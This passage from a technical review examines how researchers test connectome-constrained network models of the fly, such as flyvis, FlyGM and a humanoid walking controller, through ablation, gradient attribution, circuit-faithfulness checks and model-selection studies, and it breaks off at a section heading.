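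These findings don't match FlyGM's map in any obvious way. The most striking pattern in the recordings is a signal shared by most of the neurons, whereas FlyGM's map stands out for its differences between classes. Even the random policy's uniform map could count as consistent with the recordings if the shared signal were the only test. The time scales also differ. About 31% of the cells that Schaffer and colleagues imaged tracked running over more than 20 seconds, but FlyGM's whole sequence lasts less than one second, in which their microscope would have taken about seven images of the brain.

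In *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila*, Aimon, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that activity rose in every brain region when flies walked. Most regions responded similarly to forced walking, and in most regions the activity began at the same time as walking or later. The researchers therefore think much of this activity is feedback from the moving body. A more demanding comparison could imitate forced walking in FlyGM by letting the expert controller move the body while FlyGM only received the observations.

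If activity then rose throughout FlyGM, that would be weak evidence that it resembles the fly, because the encoder sends information about the legs to every afferent neuron. Exceptions to the general rise would be more informative. In the recordings by Aimon and colleagues, a few areas, including part of the posterior slope, became active before the fly started to walk, but only when it walked spontaneously. Schaffer and colleagues found that many neurons in the pars intercerebralis, a region rich in hormone-like signals, became less active during running. FlyGM's interface gives no particular reason to expect either pattern, so finding them in the units with the same names would be stronger evidence of a resemblance.

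### Do the effects of FLYNN's two eyes add up?

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi analysed the internal state of the navigation network FLYNN-LiDAR at the end of each attempt, for 100 arenas per condition. They measured how far the state moves when both eyes work and when only one does, and asked whether the first movement points in the same direction as the sum of the other two:

cos( d_both , d_left + d_right )

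Here each d is a displacement of the network's state, presumably from its state without vision. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are identical. The table includes the SmallWorld control, which has an artificial graph, and two versions of FLYNN without a scanner:

| Network | Scan on | Scan off or absent |
|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | 0.9955 | 0.9859 |
| SmallWorld | 0.9697 | 0.9375 |
| FLYNN, retrained | – | 0.9616 |
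| FLYNN, as published | – | 0.9998 |

A cosine of 0.9955 corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi describe the result as near-linear superposition, meaning that the effects of the two eyes add. The cosine can't establish this because it ignores length. If either eye alone moved the state by the same vector v as both eyes together, d_left + d_right would be 2v and the cosine would be 1, even though the second eye added nothing. A test of superposition would also compare the lengths of d_both and d_left + d_right.

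Even genuine addition would reveal little about the fly's wiring. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so any network of this type adds its inputs when its activity is weak. SmallWorld also has a high cosine, and with the scan on, it scores slightly higher than the retrained FLYNN, which has the fly's wiring. The final state also depends on where the robot ended up, and a robot with two working eyes reaches the goal more often than a robot with one.

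With both eyes off, turning on the LiDAR scan changed the network's state less in FLYNN-LiDAR than in SmallWorld. A score comparing the average states with and without the scan was 1.07 for FLYNN-LiDAR and 2.90 for SmallWorld. Yet the scan raised FLYNN-LiDAR's success rate more, by 19.4 points compared with 16.8 for SmallWorld. The size of a change in activity is therefore not a reliable sign of how useful it is. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi describe these analyses as correlational and don't claim to have found a mechanism.

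This analysis treats the state as one long list of numbers and ignores the neurons' names, so it could be applied to any unlabelled network. Splitting the displacement by cell class would at least show which neurons change when an eye fails, and whether they are the ones that receive that eye's signals in the fly.

### A humanoid robot with an idle pathway

In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an existing controller for a simulated Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid robot. They changed the controller's inputs and internal state, rather than only recording its activity, to see what the robot's walking depends on. The controller's core has 3,609 units with labels from the male fly's wiring map: 1,286 descending neurons, 2,188 interneurons and 135 motor neurons. The motor units set targets for 12 leg joints and three waist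 joints, while the arms stay in fixed positions. In the fly, the interneurons and motor neurons belong to the segment that controls the front legs.

The core updates 50 times per second:

h(t+1) = (1 − α) · h(t) + α · max( 0, W · h(t) + B · u(t) + b )

W contains 101,263 connections between units. The input u combines 82 numbers about the body and the movement command with the output of a separate branch that processes a depth image of the ground ahead. B connects u to every unit in the core through about 231,000 weights, more than twice as many as W has. Even the units labelled as motor neurons therefore receive information about the body directly, without the intermediate steps a reader would expect from the label.

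Guan and colleagues tested the controller on seven terrains, at three speeds and from three starting angles. It completed 61 of the 63 combinations. A reference controller that also received terrain heights at 187 points completed 62. Success meant staying up for 12 seconds and covering at least 70% of the commanded distance. It did not require walking straight, and one successful run ended more than 3 metres to the side. In one of the two failures, the robot stayed upright on a staircase but climbed too slowly, and in the other it wandered off the edge of the rough terrain.

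The robot walked up and down those stairs without seeing them, because the depth input was constant throughout. The depth branch's output, which Guan and colleagues call the descending output, was zero in all 37,785 policy calls of these runs. At 252 recorded moments, they replaced the depth image with each of three artificial patterns and, separately, erased the branch's memory. Neither change affected the robot's commands. When they instead erased the 82 inputs describing the body and the command, the most affected output typically changed by about 1.5 units, or roughly 0.4 radians in a joint's target position.

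An exact zero is plausible because the branch ends in max(0, x). If every x is well below zero, moderate changes to the image leave the output at zero. A realistic depth image shown for several steps might still produce a nonzero output, but Guan and colleagues didn't try one. They also don't know why the branch is inactive, because they have no record of the training.

The descending units in the core can be active during walking because B drives them directly. In a map of activity by class, like FlyGM's, they would look like a brain sending commands to the legs, even though the branch that should supply the visual part of those commands contributes nothing. Recording the branch shows that it is silent, but testing whether it would respond to a change in the scene requires changing its input.

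The other main intervention was to set all 3,609 core units to zero before every policy call. Without this reset, the controller succeeded in 19 of 21 conditions. With it, it succeeded in none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. This is strong evidence that the controller depends on the state it carries from one step to the next. It's much weaker evidence about the connections in W, because with h(t) at zero the update reduces to

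h(t+1) = α · max( 0, B · u(t) + b )

The reset therefore removes both each unit's own memory and all communication between units. It also weakens activity. A unit with an α of 0.2 reaches only a fifth of the level it would reach under steady input, even if it had no recurrent connections. The robot may have fallen partly because its motor units were too weak. Setting W to zero while keeping each unit's memory would separate these effects, and removing individual cell types could further narrow down the cause.

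Even then, it would be hard to say what the fly's wiring contributes. According to the controller's files, its labels come from the male fly's map. The signs of its weights match the labels wherever a label gives a sign. But the files don't include the original biological wiring or the rules for selecting neurons and connections, and there is no record of which weights training could change. Guan and colleagues also had no rewired version to test. Comparing W with the published male map might show how many of W's connections exist in the animal, but they don't report doing this.

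## Finding circuits by intervening on named cell types

Setting every unit of a controller to zero can show that its internal state matters, but finding out which cells or connections matter requires removing named parts separately. The most thorough attempt so far is *FlyHack*, in which Dhawan tests interpretability methods on flyvis and its ensemble of 50 trained copies.

flyvis is not a policy: it estimates the motion in a film, and its estimate never affects what it receives next. The lessons about method should still apply to policies, because they concern what happens when somebody removes part of a trained network and interprets the damage. The findings about particular cells may not apply, since a network trained to walk could use the same cells differently.

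Silencing a cell type is also harder to interpret in a control policy, because it changes how the body moves, which changes the sensory input to all the other cells. Replaying the intact policy's recorded observations to the damaged network, as suggested earlier for FlyGM, would separate the direct effect of silencing from the effect of the changed input.

### Cutting every connection class

In flyvis, all connections from one cell type to another share a trained strength, so setting that strength to zero cuts the whole connection class. With only 604 classes, Dhawan could cut each in turn and measure the result in ten of the 50 models.

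Language models are much harder to test this way. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Researchers usually estimate the effect of cutting each connection rather than measure it, so they have little to check their estimates against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, derived their attribution method from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the method from errors in the model. Cutting every connection in turn and measuring the effect solves this problem, at least for single connections.

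Dhawan measures two behaviours. In the first, a striped pattern called a grating drifts across the eye, and the score M is the estimated motion in the true direction. In the second, the grating's dark and bright stripes swap at every step. flyvis then reports motion in the opposite direction, and M is the size of that reversed estimate. The effect of removing connection class j is

e_j = ( M_intact − M_without j ) / M_intact

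If M falls from 10 to 4, the effect is 0.6. Dhawan repeated every measurement three times, for a total of about 145,000, because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly. The same connections mattered most in each repeat, but the order of connections with effects near zero varied.

### What replaces a removed signal

A neuron downstream of a cut still needs some input in place of the missing signal. Dhawan compares four choices:

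- With zero replacement, the connection carries nothing.
- With same-stimulus mean replacement, it carries its own average current from the film that the test uses.
- With held-out mean replacement, it carries its average current from six other films, which show motion in three other directions.
- With counterfactual replacement, it carries the current that it had, frame by frame, during the film for the other behaviour.

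The four-neuron touch circuit shows how much this choice matters. Suppose neuron I has a threshold of 4, so it inhibits O only when something touches both sides. Its connection to O carries 0 for a touch on the left or right alone and −32 for a touch on both. The table gives O's activity after an investigator replaces that signal. The held-out mean is the signal's average over the other two kinds of touch, and the counterfactual swaps the signals for "left" and "both".

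| Signal from I to O | O after a touch on the left | O after a touch on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | 4 | 8 |
| Same-stimulus mean | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out mean | 0 | 8 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 8 |

Replacing the connection's value with its same-stimulus mean makes the connection look useless, because the replacement is identical to the original. Replacing it with zero changes the response only when both sides are touched. The other two replacements also disrupt the response to a single touch, because they add inhibition from another stimulus.

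*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage: deletion, which removes information the network needs, and spoofing, which inserts a misleading signal. The paper calls an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the current input, as with zero or a held-out mean. Replacing activity with a same-stimulus mean is only a partial ablation, because that mean depends on the input.

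Even a total ablation can spoof, meaning that the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. To limit this, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On one language task in GPT-2 small, this constant did only 11% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the apparent importance under zero replacement therefore came from spoofing. Dhawan sensibly uses the held-out mean as the main standard, but the size of an effect still combines damage from lost information with damage from spoofing.

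### Estimating the effects from gradients

Gradient methods avoid having to run the network again for every cut. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one quantity inside the network changed slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this sensitivity by the size of the replacement. For a connection from u to v, its estimate of the change in a score L is

( z′_u − z_u ) · ∂L / ∂(input to v)

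where z_u is the original signal and z′_u the replacement. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, needed only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the connections in a language model this way.

EAP assumes that the output changes linearly, and this fails wherever the response is flat. In the touch circuit, a touch on both sides gives O an input of 8 − 32 = −24. Weakening the inhibition slightly leaves O silent, so the gradient and the EAP score are both zero. Yet cutting the inhibitory connection raises O to 8.

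Integrated gradients handle this case by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual value x:

IG_i = ( x_i − x′_i ) · ∫ ∂F( x′ + α·( x − x′ ) ) / ∂x_i dα , with α from 0 to 1

Here the connection from I to O can start at zero strength and gradually increase along the path. O's activity is then max(0, 8 − 32α). Its slope is −32 until α reaches a quarter and zero afterwards, so the integral of the slope is −8, which is exactly how much the full connection changes O's activity. In general, the inputs' attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and at x′, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

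In flyvis, the estimate must also take account of what replaces the missing signal. Dhawan's version of EAP for a held-out mean or counterfactual estimates the loss in M as

w_j · ∂M/∂w_j − r_j · ∂M/∂x

The first term estimates how much M falls when the connection, of strength w_j, is removed. The second subtracts the effect of adding the replacement current r_j to the receiving neurons' input x. Suppose that M rises by one for each unit of current. Connection A carries a current of 11 on this film and 10 on all the others, while connection B carries 3 on this film and averages zero on the others. Setting the current to zero lowers M by 11 for A and 3 for B, but replacing it with its held-out mean lowers M by 1 for A and 3 for B. A score with only the first term would rank A above B, which is the wrong order for mean replacement.

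### How well the estimates match

Dhawan compares the estimates with the measured effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 most important connections are also in the method's top 20, on average. A random choice of 20 connections would include fewer than one of them on average.

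| Method | Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement in the experiment | Correlation, drifting grating | Correlation, inverting grating | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| EAP | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| EAP | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 11.4 |
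| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 9.8 |

For held-out means, EAP's correlation averages 0.872 over both behaviours when the score matches the experiment and 0.126 when it doesn't. Among the top 100 connections by measured effect, the correlation is still 0.783 when the two match and 0.132 when they don't, so connections with tiny effects don't explain the gap.

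The mismatched scores still identify the important connections fairly well. Between a random top-20 connection and another random connection, the mismatched EAP score ranks the top-20 one higher 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched score. Either score can produce a shortlist for further experiments. Claiming that one connection matters more than another requires the matched score, and even its top 20 omits about seven of the true top 20.

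Which connections rank as most important also depends on the type of replacement used in the experiment. On average, the measured top 20 lists under zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement have only 6.6 connections in common for the drifting grating, and only 5.3 for the inverting grating. A top 20 list based on a single replacement therefore includes many connections that another reasonable test would leave out.

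Surprisingly, EAP does better than integrated gradients here. Hanna and colleagues found the reverse on many language tasks, where combining EAP with integrated gradients gave circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better. The path used for integrated gradients may explain the difference. Dhawan strengthens all 604 connection classes together, so most of the path runs through networks much weaker than the trained one. The experiment instead removes one class from an otherwise intact network, and EAP takes its gradient from that intact network.

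EAP's accuracy in flyvis may not carry over to other networks. In a small language model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. Anyone who applies EAP to a walking policy should therefore cut a sample of connections and check the scores against the measured effects.

### How leaked information makes circuits look small

To count as a circuit that sufficiently explains a behaviour, a set of important connections should reproduce that behaviour when everything else is removed. Dhawan tests this with eight clips of gratings that drift forwards and backwards in four directions. A clip counts as reproduced if the reduced network's estimate is within 45 degrees of the full model's estimate and between half and twice its size, and if the network's activity doesn't become excessive. A set passes if it reproduces at least six of the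 eight clips.

With all other connections set to zero, the search found no set of up to 60 connections that passed in any of the ten models, even though it chose each addition to improve the score. Adding connections in order of their measured individual effects required a median of 320 to pass, more than half the network. Knowing exactly what each connection does alone is therefore not enough to find a compact circuit, because connections work in combination.

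With same-stimulus means, by contrast, the search passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets contain no route from the photoreceptors to the decoder, so the film can't reach the output.

The information about the direction of motion comes from the replacement currents. Each of the roughly 600 removed connections is replaced by its average current for the given clip. These averages differ between clips, and the decoder can read the direction from them collectively.

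The leak also made the methods appear especially likely to miss inhibitory connections, a blind spot that Dhawan had predicted. With same-stimulus means, 56% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed were inhibitory, as were 63% of those that EAP missed. With held-out means and matched scores, these shares fell to 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% among all important connections.

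The same mistake is easy to make with a policy. If a researcher replaces a neuron's activity during a left turn with its average over that turn, the average may still indicate that the fly is turning left. The average should instead come from other episodes, with different turns and speeds.

A lax success criterion can mislead as much as a leak. In an earlier test, Dhawan accepted any set of connections that kept more than 80% of the original output on one stimulus, with no upper limit on the output. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but similar small sets sometimes produced over a thousand times the original output, and the sets that passed reproduced at most two of the eight clips.

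Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies, each of which tested circuits slightly differently, and found that seemingly minor choices of method can change a circuit's score considerably.

### Silencing T4 and T5

In the textbook account of fly motion vision, T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and each type has four subtypes, one for each main direction. If flyvis works the same way, silencing all eight subtypes should ruin its estimate of motion.

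Dhawan had predicted that all 50 models would fail with T4 and T5 silenced. In 40 of them, silencing left at most two of the eight clips intact, and none in 18 of those. Three or four clips stayed intact in eight models, and six in the remaining two, enough for those two to pass as working normally. An investigator who studied one of those two would conclude that T4 and T5 were unnecessary. All 50 models have the same wiring and learned the same task, but they can still perform it through different mechanisms.

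The result is weaker evidence about the circuit than it appears, because eight of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads are the T4 and T5 subtypes. Silencing these cells removes part of the decoder's input as well as their influence on other neurons. One could separate these effects by silencing only the cells' connections within the fly network in one test and only their input to the decoder in another. FlyGM has the same problem with its efferent neurons, which its trained decoder reads directly.

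Dhawan also silenced each cell type separately in the ten models. Mi4 was among the ten most influential types in every model, and Mi1 in nine. Both belong to the textbook pathway, but only two to six of each model's ten most influential types did. TmY15, T2 and C2, which lie outside the pathway, were also in the top ten in multiple models.

### What counts as a working motion circuit

To find small circuits without involving the decoder, Dhawan checks whether the T4 and T5 cells keep their preference for a direction when most other cell types are silent. The strength of the preference is

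DSI = ( R_pref − R_null ) / ( |R_pref| + |R_null| )

where R_pref is the response to motion near the preferred direction and R_null the response to the opposite motion. A subtype passes if its DSI is at least half its value in the full model and its preferred direction has moved by no more than 45 degrees. A circuit meets the criterion if six of the eight subtypes pass.

All the circuits include 21 core types: the photoreceptors, the five lamina cell types that first receive their signals, and T4 and T5. With the 11 other types of the textbook pathway added, the circuit met the criterion in only 4 of 50 models. Dhawan then added whichever types helped most, up to 15. The circuit then met the criterion in 25 models, after a median of seven additions.

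| Cell types active | Models that met the criterion |
|---|---|
| Core and textbook pathway | 4 of 50 |
| Core and up to 15 types chosen by search | 25 of 50 |

Mi1 appears in all 25 successful sets and TmY15 in 23, although TmY15 isn't part of the textbook pathway. The textbook types preserved tuning better than randomly chosen types. Of 1,000 sets with 11 random additions, 989 preserved no subtype's tuning and the other 11 preserved one subtype's, while the textbook set preserved at least one subtype's in 36 of 50 models.

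The low success rate of the textbook pathway is not strong evidence against the textbook. Silencing a cell type replaces its activity with zero, so T4 and T5 lose any steady current from the silenced types as well as the information those types carry. Cells that only set T4's background level would then look essential to motion detection. Replacing the silenced types' activity with held-out means would test this, but Dhawan used held-out means only for connections.

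The criterion has three other weaknesses. It compares each circuit with its own full model, not with a fly. Only 190 of the full models' 400 preferred directions lie within 45 degrees of the direction biologists have measured, and about 100 would by chance. Lappalainen and colleagues found realistic tuning mainly in the models that did best at the task.

DSI also has a maximum of 1. Responses of 5 and −1 reach it, but so do responses of 0.01 and −0.01, so a nearly silent cell can look perfectly tuned. In the full models, 140 of the 400 DSI values are exactly 1.

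Finally, the criterion doesn't limit how strong the responses can be. Dhawan added a limit for the six successful circuits among the first ten models, requiring R_pref − R_null to be between half and twice its original value. Only two of the six still met the criterion, and in one of the others only a single subtype passed. Nobody has applied this check to the other 19 circuits, so the figure of 25 out of 50 is best read as an upper estimate.

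The size of a circuit also depends on whether one counts cell types or connection classes. In the six models, the search added only four to nine cell types, but these brought in 71 to 164 connection classes. Dhawan could remove all but 13 to 31 of those classes. The core has another 184, however, so even the smallest circuit has 197 classes, a third of the network. Many removals were nearly tied, so another run might have kept different classes.

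### The same questions about a walking circuit

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these lessons do apply to motor control. It re-examined a published 148-neuron walking circuit, which includes three interneurons, in a connectome-based simulation. The simulation, like that of Pugliese and colleagues described earlier, is not a trained policy. The circuit kept its rhythm with all 32 new sets of random values for the parameters that the connectome doesn't supply. Removing any one of the three interneurons stopped the circuit from working.

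The complete network does not necessarily need all three neurons. In the full simulation of Pugliese and colleagues, other inhibitory neurons could stand in for the one in the reduced circuit. The reduced circuit leaves out those substitutes, so a neuron that is necessary there may not be necessary in the full network.

Which circuits qualified also depended on the allowed loss in performance and on the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues allowed an average loss of 0.05 in their rhythm score, the published circuit was the only one of its size to pass. At 0.10, other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed. With everything else unchanged, two different tasks gave circuits of 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons that every circuit had to keep, these two circuits contained 11 distinct neurons, only three of which were in both.

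Their method includes testing the input and output neurons with nothing in between, which would be a valuable check for any policy. In their model of the whole nervous system, these neurons alone failed every time. But they were enough in a model of the nerve cord in which all connections were excitatory, so a search for a small circuit there would have succeeded whichever neurons it added. The equivalent check for Jin and colleagues' FlyGM would keep only the afferent and efferent neurons and the trained networks attached to them.

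### flyvis and convolutional networks

Dhawan also asked whether flyvis behaves more like a fly than an ordinary network does. Dhawan compared flyvis with convolutional networks of three sizes, which were trained on the same task and see the last 300 milliseconds of the film. The smallest has 8,161 parameters, as many as flyvis and its decoder together, and the largest has almost a million.

One test is whether a model reproduces the reverse-phi illusion, in which flies and humans see a moving pattern as moving backwards when its dark and bright areas swap at every step. A black-and-white grating is a poor stimulus for this test, because swapping its stripes is the same as shifting it by half a period. If the grating also moves forward by a quarter of a period, the total shift is three quarters, which looks identical to a quarter backwards. With this grating, 49 of 50 flyvis models signalled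 backward motion, but that was the pattern's actual direction, so the result doesn't show that they reproduce the illusion.

Dhawan therefore used a version with grey stripes between the swapping ones, as in experiments on flies. The result depended heavily on the speed and width of the stripes. With wide stripes at 66 degrees per second, the estimate reversed in 37 of 50 flyvis models and 13 of 15 convolutional networks. With narrow stripes at 99 degrees per second, it reversed in 46 flyvis models but only 4 convolutional networks. A network can show the illusion without fly wiring, though flyvis shows it more often in some conditions. Subtracting the average brightness of each frame can make even this version look like backward motion.

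The results were clearer for a second illusion, in which flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps. This response depends on T4 and T5. For each orientation of the ramps, only three flyvis models signaled the right direction, and none did so for both orientations. No convolutional network passed the test. The wiring and the task together were not enough to reproduce this illusion.

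The networks were also similar in how easily small, deliberately chosen (adversarial) changes to the film could reverse their estimates. Dhawan looked for the smallest change that would do this, measured as a fraction of the grating's contrast. At moderate contrasts, the smallest found was 0.23 to 0.27 for flyvis, 0.19 to 0.21 for the two larger convolutional networks, and 0.13 to 0.14 for the smallest network. At low contrasts, reversing the largest convolutional network's estimate took a slightly bigger change than reversing flyvis's. Random noise of the same strength as the successful changes never reversed an estimate in 660 attempts.

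None of these differences isolates the effect of the wiring, because the networks also differ in other ways. flyvis is recurrent, has a time constant for each cell type and shares parameters among cells of the same type, while the convolutional networks have none of these features. It also trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the convolutional networks. flyvis performs worse at the task, reducing the error by about 6% relative to always answering "no motion", while the smallest convolutional network reduces it by 9% and the largest by 15%. flyvis's figure may be inflated, because some of the test films were probably in its training set.

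### Recurrent controls without the detailed wiring

Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, including the lead author of flyvis, use closer controls in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026). They trained decoders to judge from the networks' activity whether an approaching object would hit the observer. The first control has the same equations and cell types as flyvis but learns the signs and strengths of its connections. It has five times as many connections as flyvis, and any two connected cell types can link across a wider neighbourhood. The second is a pruned version of the first, with the same number of connections as flyvis.

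The larger control was more robust than flyvis to almost every disturbance. The pruned control was more robust than flyvis to every adversarial attack but less robust to flicker. The advantage of flyvis was that it needed only about a quarter of the larger control's computation, but the pruned control needed just as little. The saving therefore comes from the small number of connections, regardless of which connections they are.

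Even these controls don't isolate the effect of the wiring. The pruned network has 1.5 million trained parameters, while flyvis has 734. It also had extra training after pruning, and there is only one trained copy of each network. No single model in the flyvis ensemble had correct tuning in all eight T4 and T5 subtypes, so Garcia-Duran and colleagues made their flyvis copy by giving the best model another model's parameters for one subtype. A cleaner test would rewire the fly's connection classes, keep the 734 shared parameters and train a full ensemble with each wiring.

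The study's most useful result for interpretability is a prediction. Garcia-Duran and colleagues used gradients to design a surface texture that makes the system misjudge a collision as a miss. They then found a similar texture, just as far from anything in the training set, that restored the right answer, so unfamiliarity wasn't the cause. What changed was a simple measure of motion:

g = average of [ C_in(t − τ) · C_out(t) − C_out(t − τ) · C_in(t) ]

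C is the brightness at a point relative to the average. C_in and C_out are its values at two neighbouring points, with the C_out point further from the centre, and τ is a delay of 80 milliseconds. When an object expands, the same brightness reaches the inner point first and the outer point later, so g is positive. Swapping dark and bright between those two times, as in reverse-phi, reverses the sign of one factor in each product and makes g negative. The misleading texture also makes g negative. A texture designed only to lower g, without using the network, cut the estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3.

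Experimenters could show such a texture to living flies and test whether they fail to escape. A fly might still escape, because flyvis lacks the cells that detect approaching objects and trigger the escape. If the texture did fool flies, that would support the idea that their motion detectors depend on g. It wouldn't show that the detailed wiring is responsible, since g depends only on the film and convolutional networks can also show reverse-phi.

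## Why the same wiring can hold different mechanisms

Underdetermination means that the wiring and the task are compatible with more than one internal mechanism, as in the two copies of flyvis that still detected motion without T4 and T5. A connectome leaves out gains, thresholds and time constants, and different combinations of these can produce the same output.

A new four-neuron circuit shows how. A sensor S excites two neurons, A and B. A excites the output neuron O, B inhibits it, and every connection has one synapse. The activity of A or B is its input multiplied by its gain, and O's activity is A's minus B's. The table shows two networks with this wiring when S has an activity of 10:

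| | Gain of A | Gain of B | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of O | O with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Network 2 | 5 | 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The output is

O = ( g_A − g_B ) · S

so any two gains that differ by 2 give the same output for every value of S. Training that scores only the output can find this difference but not the gains themselves, however long it runs. B does nothing in network 1, while in network 2 it cancels 60% of the drive from A. An account of B based on one network would be wrong about the other.

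Recording either A or B would determine both gains. If B's activity is 30, its gain must be 3, so A's gain must be 5. Recording S or O would add nothing. The inference also relies on the wiring diagram. If the strength of the connection from A to O were unknown, A could have an activity of 50 and a weight of 1, or an activity of 5 and a weight of 10.

### How many neurons to record

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of this problem and tests it on pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network stands in for an animal. The student network has the same connections as the teacher, but not the same neuronal gains and biases (a bias acts like the thresholds used earlier). Because the teacher is simulated, the researchers know its true activity and can check the student's against it.

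Training a network on a task recovers the behaviour but often not the activity behind it. Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory, that the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics of a network that performs a specific task.

Training the student to match a few of the teacher's neurons works much better. The teachers included networks based on two fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for head direction in the adult. The student could predict the activity of the other neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones, but students without the connectome failed at this.

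The number of recordings the student needs depends on the dimension of the activity, not on the number of neurons. The dimension is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons do. If three patterns account for the activity of 10,000 neurons, the student needs about as many recordings as it would for 100 neurons that follow three patterns.

A simplified case suggests why. Suppose the wiring has so much repeated structure that each neuron's input is a mixture of d shared signals κ:

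input_i(t) = m_i1 · κ_1(t) + … + m_id · κ_d(t)

The wiring diagram supplies the mixing weights m, but the signals are unknown. Recording M neurons at T moments gives M · T measurements. The unknowns are d · T signal values, plus a gain and a bias for each recorded neuron, so a solution needs roughly

M · T ≥ d · T + 2M

With three signals and 100 moments, recording three neurons gives 300 measurements, slightly too few for the 306 unknowns. Recording four gives 400 measurements for 308 unknowns. The formula does not include the size of the network. Once the signals are known, they determine the input to every unrecorded neuron, up to an overall scale. Each unrecorded neuron's gain and bias remain uncertain, so predictions should be good but not perfect.

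The choice of neurons to record also matters. In the circuit above, A and B were informative but S and O were not. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons experimenters should record first.

### Fifty models of the fly's motion vision

The best-known evidence from a real connectome comes from flyvis, which is not a policy. Lappalainen and colleagues trained it 50 times without recordings of neural activity and compared the ten best models with measurements from 26 published studies. The ensemble's median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening is known, and the model with the lowest task error was correct for 30.

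The ensemble also predicts the preferences of 33 other types. Lappalainen and colleagues treat agreement among the models as a measure of confidence, but agreement can't reveal errors that all the models share.

To see where the models disagree, the team showed them all the same films and recorded one neuron of each cell type. They used a method that places similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map, and then looked for clusters. The models fell into three clusters for T4c, the T4 subtype that prefers upward motion in a living fly:

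| T4c's preference for moving bright edges | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The cluster with the correct preference has the lowest error, but its lead over the cluster with the opposite preference is less than 0.4%.

The two directions come from different mechanisms on the same wiring. T4c receives excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 at the centre of its visual field, and inhibition from Mi4 on one side and Mi9 on the other. In the correct cluster, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the centre before it reaches Mi4's side, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. A bright edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition early enough to suppress the response. In the other cluster, Mi4 and Mi9 swap responses, so the inhibition for bright edges comes from the opposite side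 and T4c prefers downward motion.

Recording T4c therefore narrows down the candidate models, as recording B does in the small circuit. Knowing that T4c prefers upward motion rules out every cluster except the first, whose models also give Mi4 and Mi9 the correct preferences.

### Can the task score pick the right mechanism?

Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error had more realistic direction tuning in T4, T5 and their input cells, with a correlation of 0.60. They suggested that task error might therefore help rank models by how likely they are to predict real activity.

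*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026) retrained ensembles under nominally identical conditions and compared them with measured responses in the fly's motion pathway. Task performance stayed similar, but the cluster of models with the lowest error did not reliably match the fly's tuning. Small changes in the performance measures could also change how the clusters ranked. The study concludes that task error alone is not enough to identify a mechanism.

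The studies conflict less than they appear to. A correlation of 0.60 means that task error accounts for about 36% of the variation in how realistic the tuning is, so the model with the lowest error can still have the wrong tuning. The correlation could also come mainly from the worst models having poor tuning, even if the order among the best is close to chance. With a gap of only 0.4%, the same cluster probably wouldn't rank first every time. The retraining study also doesn't contradict the median predictions, which combine several models instead of choosing one.

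The studies disagree mainly about how to select models, and the later study is more convincing. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that in the original ensemble's model with the best validation score, T4d prefers darkening instead of brightening and is only weakly sensitive to direction. The second-best model correctly reproduces T4d's preference for brightening. Someone who studied only the best-scoring model would therefore have drawn a false conclusion about T4d.

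### How missing parameters affect claims about wiring

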